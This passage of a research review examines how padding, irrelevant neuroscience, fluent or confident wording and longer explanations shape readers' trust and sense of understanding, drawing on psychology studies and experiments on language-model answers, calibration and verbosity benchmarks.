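The neuroscience versions include the added claim that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Even if that is true and new to the reader, it only concerns where in the brain something happens. The reader wanted to know why it happens, so the addition fails the relevance test for a contribution.

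Eighty-one novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones, and Väth and colleagues quote averages of 0.88 and −0.28 from the original study. Adding neuroscience made the circular explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. Taking the course apparently didn't protect the students, who were more attracted to the irrelevant additions than the novices were.

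### Separating length from science

The neuroscience versions were also longer, so the novices might have been responding to length alone. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with four of the original findings. They padded the plain explanations with unnecessary psychological wording and shortened the neuroscience explanations, so that each kind came in a short and a long version. According to the paper's method section, 381 students and online workers took part, although its abstract gives 322.

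| Change to the explanation | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From circular to good | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| From no neuroscience to irrelevant neuroscience | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| From short to long | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Extra length and irrelevant neuroscience had separate effects of about the same size, each nearly a third as large as the effect of replacing a restatement with a real explanation. If the two effects simply add up, a long restatement with some neuroscience in it makes up almost two-thirds of the difference between a plain restatement and a real explanation.

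Weisberg and colleagues then showed people a good and a circular explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equal. People chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, and in 72.0% when both did. The figure fell to 51.7% when only the circular one mentioned the brain. Students accounted for most of this drop. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others complained that naming a brain area didn't explain anything.

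Technical vocabulary made no difference in a third study. Explanations that mentioned "brain scans" and a "visual area" did as well as ones that mentioned fMRI and the parietal lobe. People seemed to like the idea that the brain was involved.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings of both good and circular explanations. But when they added irrelevant social psychology instead, the explanations got longer and ratings didn't rise. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that these additions may have seemed off-topic, which could have cancelled out any benefit from length. If so, padding works best when it seems relevant to the question, as a restatement of the user's request easily would.

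An empty label can have a similar effect. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred an explanation that also named the phenomenon, although the name explained nothing. An assistant could add such a label by telling the cook that her beans are cooking slowly because of "altitude-related cooking delay".

### How well the effect has held up

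Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants in total. On average, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). They also found signs of publication bias (studies with weak results going unpublished), so the true average could be smaller. They would expect a new experiment to find an effect between −0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations.

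Irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they reached a jury verdict or rated how convincing something was. Irrelevant detail may therefore do more to make readers feel they have understood something than to change what they decide. The effect was also stronger when the same people saw texts with and without neuroscience, so being able to compare them does not seem to help readers discount the irrelevant detail.

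Pictures of brains, unlike neuroscience text, seem to add little persuasive power. A widely cited 2008 study had found that a brain image makes the text beside it more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to extend that result and failed, then repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and did not confirm it. Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the research in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that pictures added nothing to the effect of neuroscience text.

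Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor later reported that the effect extends to other sciences. In their study, people preferred explanations that referred to a more basic science, even when the reference was irrelevant. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate this, from a student project. The attempt failed (*p* = .376), but it also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones (*p* = .062), which had been a particularly strong effect in the original. An experiment that can't clearly detect that difference is unlikely to detect a subtler one, so this failure is weak evidence against the effect.

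### What expertise protects against

Väth and colleagues' own replication gives the most detail about expertise. They recruited 430 people at six levels of expertise, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience lecturers and professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise increased. In their fitted model, the benefit disappears slightly above the level of a degree in natural sciences. People with more expertise tended to give lower ratings when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

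Expertise helped less in spotting restatements. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, which is still positive, and the gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. One reason may be that experts can supply the missing mechanism from memory without noticing that the text left it out. Ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and circular explanations, so a single example can mislead.

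Väth and colleagues had earlier used the explanations of overestimated knowledge in a lecture course for biology and biochemistry students. Over several years, 887 students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the circular one, from −0.04 to 0.07. These students responded more like the experts of 2008 than the novices. The class results settled into this pattern only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason for caution about the many smaller studies in this field.

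### Ease mistaken for truth or understanding

Psychologists often explain the appeal of well-written text by processing fluency. A reader may find it hard to judge whether a claim is true, whether its author is clever, or whether she has understood it. If the text is easy to read, she may base her answer on that feeling of ease without working out what caused it. This often works, because things we already know are easy to process. It fails when the ease comes from something unrelated, such as a clear typeface.

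Ease of reading can't fully explain the results above. A review of 755 words takes more effort to read than one of 268, and mentioning frontal lobe circuitry doesn't make a sentence easier to read. Readers may have taken length as a sign of thoroughness and neuroscience as a sign of authority. With all three shortcuts, readers judge a text's content by its surface, but the shortcuts can conflict, because padding can make a text look thorough while making it more tiring to read.

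Lectures provide some of the clearest evidence that ease affects how well people feel they understand, because researchers can test what students learned. In one experiment, a lecturer recorded the same material twice, once fluently and once while slumping, looking away and speaking haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated her as better prepared and more effective, but they did not remember significantly more. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, as did Witherby and Carpenter (2022) with online lectures.

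The students overestimated how much they had learned, which they could do without believing anything false about the subject. Someone who reads a smooth answer from an assistant could also overestimate what she has learned, and later find that she can't explain the answer to anyone else. The analogy is only partial, because written text has no equivalent of a lecturer's posture and eye contact.

The link between how easy a statement is to read and whether people believe it is weaker than the theory suggests. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, gave people trivia statements in simple and complex grammar. In their first two experiments, people read the complex versions more slowly but judged them just as likely to be true. The experiments were large enough that a real effect of grammar would probably have shown up. However, people were more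 likely to judge a statement true if they had seen it before.

When an assistant repeats a user's mistaken belief in better prose, she encounters the belief a second time and may find it more believable, even though the reply contains no new evidence. Schmidt and Heck used isolated trivia, so it is a guess that this happens in conversation.

### Sentences that sound deep

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 280 undergraduates to rate ten sentences with almost no content from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The sentences came from websites that randomly arrange fashionable spiritual and scientific words into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

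The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave the ten sentences an average above 3, and only 18% gave them an average below 2.

In a later study, 114 participants rated the same ten sentences, ten real tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, motivational quotations, and plain truths. Pennycook and colleagues had chosen the tweets for their vagueness.

| Type of sentence | Average profundity, out of 5 |
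|---|---|
| Motivational quotations | 3.05 |
| Random sentences and vague tweets, combined | 2.72 |
| Plain truths, such as that most people enjoy some sort of music | 1.44 |

Together, the random sentences and the tweets scored much closer to the quotations than to the plain truths, even though the plain truths had a clear meaning. Some of this may be due to the scale, which has four options for degrees of profundity and only one for none, and to the instructions, which invited people to think about what each sentence might mean. But the same people rated the plain truths low on the same scale, so they weren't simply generous to everything.

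People who did better on reasoning problems gave the random sentences and tweets lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33) but rated the quotations about the same as other people did, which suggests an ability to tell the two apart. The evidence for this ability was weaker in a fourth study, which had 232 participants and left out the tweets. Good reasoners rated both the random sentences and the quotations a little lower, and the correlation between reasoning and telling them apart fell from 0.23 to 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

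The random sentences are well formed but not easy to understand. Pennycook and colleagues quote the philosopher Dan Sperber, who thinks that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". On that view, difficulty makes a text seem deeper, which is the opposite of what processing fluency predicts.

### Long words count against the author

Many writers seem to share Sperber's view of their readers. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford students, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that needlessly complicated language makes readers judge the writer as less intelligent.

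In the first experiment, Oppenheimer took excerpts from application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus. A second version replaced only every third such word. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, and Oppenheimer combined the two into a score from −7 to +7. The originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the most complex −2.1.

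Long words taken from a thesaurus can also make an essay worse because they don't quite fit. To test the reverse substitution, one experiment used a program to pick shorter synonyms for the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract. Readers' ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7, even though these synonyms might not fit either. Another experiment compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Readers thought the author of the simpler one was more intelligent, whether or not they knew it was Descartes.

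Two further experiments changed only how the page looked. A hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. But printing an essay with low toner raised the rating from 4.0 to 5.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to blame the author, and overcorrected.

These experiments were small, with 27 to 85 participants each, and at least two of the results are significant only on the more lenient one-tailed test. The participants were all from Stanford and might have been unusually able to see through long words. Oppenheimer also notes that experts find their own jargon easy to read, and that a long word is sometimes the right one.

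Oppenheimer's results support processing fluency, since easier text got better ratings, but they contradict the idea that any decoration impresses readers. They don't necessarily contradict Pennycook and colleagues, because the two studies asked different questions. Oppenheimer's readers were judging an author, whom they could blame for a confusing essay, while Pennycook's were looking for meaning in single sentences and may have blamed themselves when they couldn't find it.

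### Text from a language model

None of these experiments used text written by a language model. The researchers wrote or edited the texts themselves, took them from other people, or used programs that shuffle words. The experiments make it plausible that an assistant's elaboration looks like insight, but they don't prove it.

The effect may be weaker for someone who reads polished AI answers all day. *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* describes earlier studies in which fluent items seemed truer or more likeable only when people met less fluent ones in the same test. This reader has little to contrast the polished answers with. She may also know that the polish takes the model no extra effort and discount it, as Oppenheimer's readers discounted the faint printing. If she overcorrects as they did, a fluent answer could even seem less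 insightful to her.

Other differences could strengthen the effect. These experiments gave everyone the same stock neuroscience, whereas an assistant can restate a user's problem in terms that fit her exactly. Assistants also rarely pad as clumsily as Goldberg and colleagues did, so their padding may be harder to notice.

Researchers could test this directly by having the model rewrite a set of its answers at greater length, then checking claim by claim that the longer versions add no information. One group of readers would rate the short versions for insight and another would rate the long ones, and both would then answer questions about the content. The experiment would need about 250 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation. Researchers should also tell half the readers that a model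 wrote the text, to see whether knowing this makes them discount its fluency.

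## Longer explanations and confidence in the same answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a long explanation makes an answer more believable, since length might impress readers without changing what they believe. Participants saw a model's answers and judged how likely each one was to be right.

The 301 participants judged 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two models from 2022 and 2023, had each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini had answered 336 trivia questions.

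One group of 122 participants saw the models' usual explanations. The other 179 saw responses that opened with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34. A statement of certainty with no explanation had about nine.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than with a short one, and more confident with a short one than with none. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with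 long explanations and 0.57 with none.

The long explanations gave reasons that the short ones left out, so they weren't padding. Some of those reasons may have been true and new to the reader, but they didn't indicate whether the answer was right. The prompt contained the answer the model had already chosen and an instruction to explain it, so the model generated supporting reasons for wrong answers just as it did for right ones.

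### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Readers don't see a model's own confidence in its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model gives to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap is how much larger people's calibration error is than the model's. The discrimination gap is how much better the model discriminates than people do. Here are six invented answers.

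| Answer | Right? | Model's confidence | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | No | 30% | 85% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 60% |

To find the calibration error, sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ of the *N* answers, then

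calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |average confidence in *b* − share right in *b*|

The estimates are grouped into two bins, one above 50% and one below. The model's confidence averages 70% for the first three answers, of which 67% are right, and 30% for the last three, of which 33% are right, so its calibration error is about 3 percentage points. The reader's six estimates are all above 50% and average 80%, but only half the answers are right, so her calibration error is 30 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the two errors, 27 points.

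Discrimination is the share of pairs, each matching a right answer with a wrong one, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The model's score is eight of nine pairs (0.89) and the reader's is five of nine (0.56), so the discrimination gap is 0.33. If the reader gave every answer 50%, her calibration error would fall to zero, but she would not know which answers to doubt.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

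Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model said "I am sure" only when its confidence was high, and "I am not sure" when it was low. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, so nobody saw a fully matched set of explanations.

| Measure | Answers from | Model | People, usual explanations | People, matched explanations |
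|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, where the gap was already small, people were then better calibrated than the model. Matching also closed 65%, 35% and 51% of the discrimination gap for the three models, respectively.

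The original calibration gap partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the range of the models' confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a larger sample of the same trivia. People who expected its normal performance would have been overconfident whatever explanations they read. The choice of questions can't account for the discrimination gap, which doesn't depend on average confidence.

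Matching may also have seemed to work for other reasons. The matched ratings included short explanations and bare statements of certainty, and shorter text lowers confidence by itself. The prompts for unsure explanations also asked the model why it was unsure, so readers saw reasons for doubt as well as hedges. A further experiment with 81 people makes both possibilities less likely, because the model reworded its usual explanations to sound more or less sure and the researchers didn't vary length separately. Discrimination after matching was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, so the wording seems to account for most of the effect.

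Knowing when to doubt the model didn't help people answer the questions themselves. After judging each of GPT-3.5's answers, participants gave their own, and 51% were right, compared with 52% of the model's. Matching didn't improve their accuracy, presumably because they had no better answer, though outside an experiment they could have looked one up.

The remedy also needs a good measure of the model's confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that a model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by asking the model the same question repeatedly, and then by the model's verbal hedges. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number was worst, although this is the easiest method when a company doesn't expose the probabilities.

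### Overconfident wording across languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) told models to answer about 7,500 exam questions and express certainty or doubt in each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

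The researchers then showed bilingual people only the beginning of a reply to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying each figure by GPT-4o's error rate gives a 7.5% risk of relying on a wrong answer in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions.

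The models hedged more in Japanese, but readers were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging didn't protect them. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on strongly worded ones. A model that is unsure therefore has to express doubt, because removing the strong wording wouldn't be enough.

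How much doubt a phrase conveys also depends on the language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI seemed. Italian and Hindi speakers rated its most doubtful phrases as more certain than other speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated its most certain phrases as less certain. The exact differences are uncertain because each language had only seven to ten raters, but a rule tuned on English readers could mislead readers of other languages.

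Confident wording can also do harm that doesn't show up in trust ratings. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read one explanation of a model's moral judgement. A confident tone made readers less likely to notice errors in the reasoning, but it didn't change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the model.

### Explanations that reveal a mistake

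If explanations usually support whatever answer the model chose, readers need some other sign that an answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested contradictions and links to sources as possible signs. Each of 308 people answered eight questions about little-known facts, with replies from a fictitious assistant that was right half the time. Some replies included a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both.

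| Reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was right (1–7) | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it only for right ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high even with no explanation or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Three links raised confidence about as much as a paragraph, so length isn't the only thing that reassures people. Participants didn't have to read the sources to feel reassured, since 189 of the 308 never opened one.

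Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent.

Readers are much worse at noticing a missing step in an explanation than a contradiction. Park and colleagues found that people reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 39% of those with a missing step, and 16% of sound ones.

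### False trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a format that shows readers the case against an answer. High school graduates judged answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, in one of five formats. The reasoning trace is the text the model produced while working out its answer. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

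| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

All four kinds of explanation had lower false trust than the answer alone, and the two-sided explanation had the lowest. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust. The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers even more, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell. If mistakes could do serious harm, the number of wrong answers accepted is a better guide, and only the two-sided explanation and the summary clearly lowered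 it. Even that evidence is weak, because with 25 people per format, each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, and a fall from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

The results also depended on whether people thought they could solve the problem themselves. Among those who said they couldn't, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided argument, and 57% to 59% with the other three formats. False trust in this group was lowest with the trace. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments for and against, where 64% of their judgements were correct, compared with 47% with the answer alone.

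People who said they knew the answer were right 80% of the time with the bare solution, almost as often with the summary, and only 62% to 64% of the time with the trace or the two-sided explanation. They had written down their own answer first, so they could compare it with the solution, and extra text may only have given them reasons to change their minds. These figures probably come from very few judgements, since 8 correct out of 13 would give the two-sided result of 61.5%.

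### Experiments in which explanations didn't change confidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to choose between using an AI system's verdict on a factual claim and doing more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. A control group saw a restatement, such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty."

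The explanations did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict or how confident they were in their decision. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), reprints the same experiment, so it adds no separate evidence.

The most likely reason is that everyone could check the verdict. Two evidence documents were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In the control group, which saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups, so people seem to have compensated for the missing explanation by reading more. The confidence questions also differed. Steyvers and colleagues asked about confidence in the model's answer, whereas this study asked about confidence in the participant's own decision, and someone who distrusts the verdict can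 be very confident in deciding to do more research.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026) reports another null result, from a test of warnings about using language models for health information. Adding a mechanistic explanation to the warnings had no significant effect on trust (*p* = .071) or on confidence in decisions about whether to rely on a model (*p* = .773). This result doesn't contradict the others, because an explanation in a warning isn't an argument for a particular answer.

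*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which bears more directly on length, found that the length of an assistant's answers didn't predict how much users' confidence changed. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the experiment varied warmth and personalisation, and length changed only as a by-product.

Explanations can also raise users' confidence while barely improving their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. By contrast, *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that explanations raised both accuracy (by 29%) and confidence (by 25%) among 20 volunteers on a different task, evaluating trust.

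Length alone doesn't explain why these studies' results differ, since the explanations in the fact-checking experiment were much longer than the restatement but left confidence unchanged. Whether readers could check the answer explains more of the difference. Explanations increased confidence most clearly when readers knew little about the subject and had nothing else to consult. They improved judgement mainly when they gave some sign that the answer was wrong.

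### Trusting an answer and finding it informative

A reader may trust an answer because its explanation is long, or because the explanation taught her something that supports the answer. Steyvers and colleagues measured only trust, and their long explanations also contained more reasons, so readers may have been responding to the reasons rather than to the length. Testing padded explanations, like Goldberg and colleagues' padded reviews, would separate the effect of length from the effect of additional reasons.

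Kim and colleagues also asked readers whether a reply gave a good justification for its answer. Readers rated explanations for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7), and both well above answers given without an explanation (2.81 and 2.58). In the fact-checking experiment, people rated the explanations more helpful than the restatement (3.80 and 3.88 out of 5, against 3.32) but did not rely on the system more, so people can value an explanation without trusting the answer more.

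When people can't check an answer, they seem more likely to accept it if they find the explanation helpful. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

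## Programming answers compared with human experts' answers

Programmers can often check an answer by running the code, whereas readers in most experiments on trust had no easy way to check. Many programming questions also have a human answer for comparison on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues compared these accepted answers with ChatGPT's in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023). They chose 517 questions, balanced by type, popularity and whether they were posted before or after ChatGPT's release. They gave each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

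Two of the researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted answers, official documentation and tutorials as references. An answer counted as incorrect if it contained any error of fact, concept, code or terminology. It counted as wordy if any of it repeated the question or another part of the answer, was off topic, or gave background that the reader didn't need. By these standards, 52% of the answers were incorrect and 77% were wordy. Repetition was the most common kind of wordiness, found in 46% of the wordy answers.

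One unnecessary sentence was enough to make an answer count as wordy, so the finding that 77% of ChatGPT's answers were wordy doesn't show how much of their text was surplus. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, only about a quarter more than the human average of 214. Kabir and colleagues also don't report how many human answers were wordy by the same standard, though some must have contained an unnecessary sentence too.

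Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared pairs of answers. They could run code and search the web, but not look up the same question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes. The researchers didn't say which answer was ChatGPT's, but participants guessed correctly 81% of the time.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were incorrect. Choosing at random would have given about 63%, because ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

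Seven of the 12 said they had believed an incorrect answer because its explanations seemed logical and its solution was thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with a topic didn't significantly predict who missed the errors. When explaining their preferences, four participants mentioned ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, while two liked the casual style of the human answers. One said of ChatGPT's answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

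### Hardware questions in 2026

The error rate is specific to GPT-3.5, but a study from July 2026 suggests that newer models are still wordy. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify circuits. They tested Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 on 363 questions, with one model chosen at random for each. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience compared the replies with the accepted answers.

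| Judgement | Accepted answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Unnecessary background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers rated readability a tie on the remaining 6.6% of questions. So they often preferred to read the answers they had marked as bloated, but Hu and colleagues asked them only about the reading experience, not which answer was better overall.

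The redundancy figure includes alternative solutions as well as repeated and off-topic ones. A second fix that works is a contribution if the user didn't already know it, and a model that can't see the engineer's whole design may have good reason to offer three possible causes of a fault.

The comparison also favours the human answers because the person who asked had already picked each one as useful. The questionnaire also showed which answer came from the AI, so engineers who expected a model to ramble may have marked it down more readily. Most questions had only one rater, though a second person who relabelled some of them agreed about 92% of the time.

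Hu and colleagues also found that 41.3% of the AI answers covered only part of the accepted answer and 7.7% missed it, so 49% didn't fully cover it. The true error rate could be lower than 49%, because there is often more than one way to fix a circuit and the accepted answer gives only the one that satisfied the person who asked. It could also be higher, because an AI answer could cover the accepted answer completely and add something false. Hu and colleagues didn't test the code, since many of the answers were fragments that can't run alone.

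The researchers built a system that shortens answers by having a model argue, in several roles, over which solutions to keep. It cut the average number of solutions from 4.0 to 2.5 and the surrounding text by 31%, while an LLM judge's rating of the solutions rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5. To test whether the cuts were harmless, the researchers compared the deleted background with the accepted answers. For the two models they report, 97% and 99% of the deleted background was also missing from the accepted answers. But accepted answers seldom contain much background, so almost any deletion would have passed this check.

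### Counting the surplus

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure surplus text directly, with a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough: 60 unclear messages such as "help" or "42", 126 questions about a single fact, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they considered correct, clear and sufficient. If that reply has *B* characters and the model's has *L*, then

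YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*)

For a prompt about the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal reply is "0", which is one character. A reply with the Fahrenheit figure as well and an explanation that pressure and impurities can shift the freezing point has 147 characters, so its YapScore is 146.

A model's score for each type of prompt is its median YapScore, and its overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the three medians. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and settings, the newest from late 2025. The table shows six of them.

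| Model | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least wordy model, although Kabir and colleagues had found most of GPT-3.5's answers wordy. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since a Stack Overflow question gives a model much more to repeat and explain than a request for a single fact. Among 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

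YapBench doesn't check whether a reply is correct. One of its prompts asks for the capital of Australia, and the reply "Sydney" would get a perfect score of zero because it is shorter than "Canberra". Borisov and colleagues reason that almost any model can answer such easy questions. That is fair for the minimal answer, but not for any text the model adds after it. When they asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

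A character count also doesn't distinguish a useful fact from "Great question!" In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) separate the two by sorting the text of 500 responses into six categories. The responses came from ten models and mostly answered factual questions. The examples below are invented answers to the Canberra question.

| Category | Example | Share of text |
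|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | Canberra. | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | It lies inland, between Sydney and Melbourne. | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | Kangaroos are good swimmers. | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The capital is where the federal parliament sits. | 11.5% |
| Conversational phrases | I hope that helps! | 5.2% |
| Redundant text | So the capital is Canberra. | About 2% (the remainder) |

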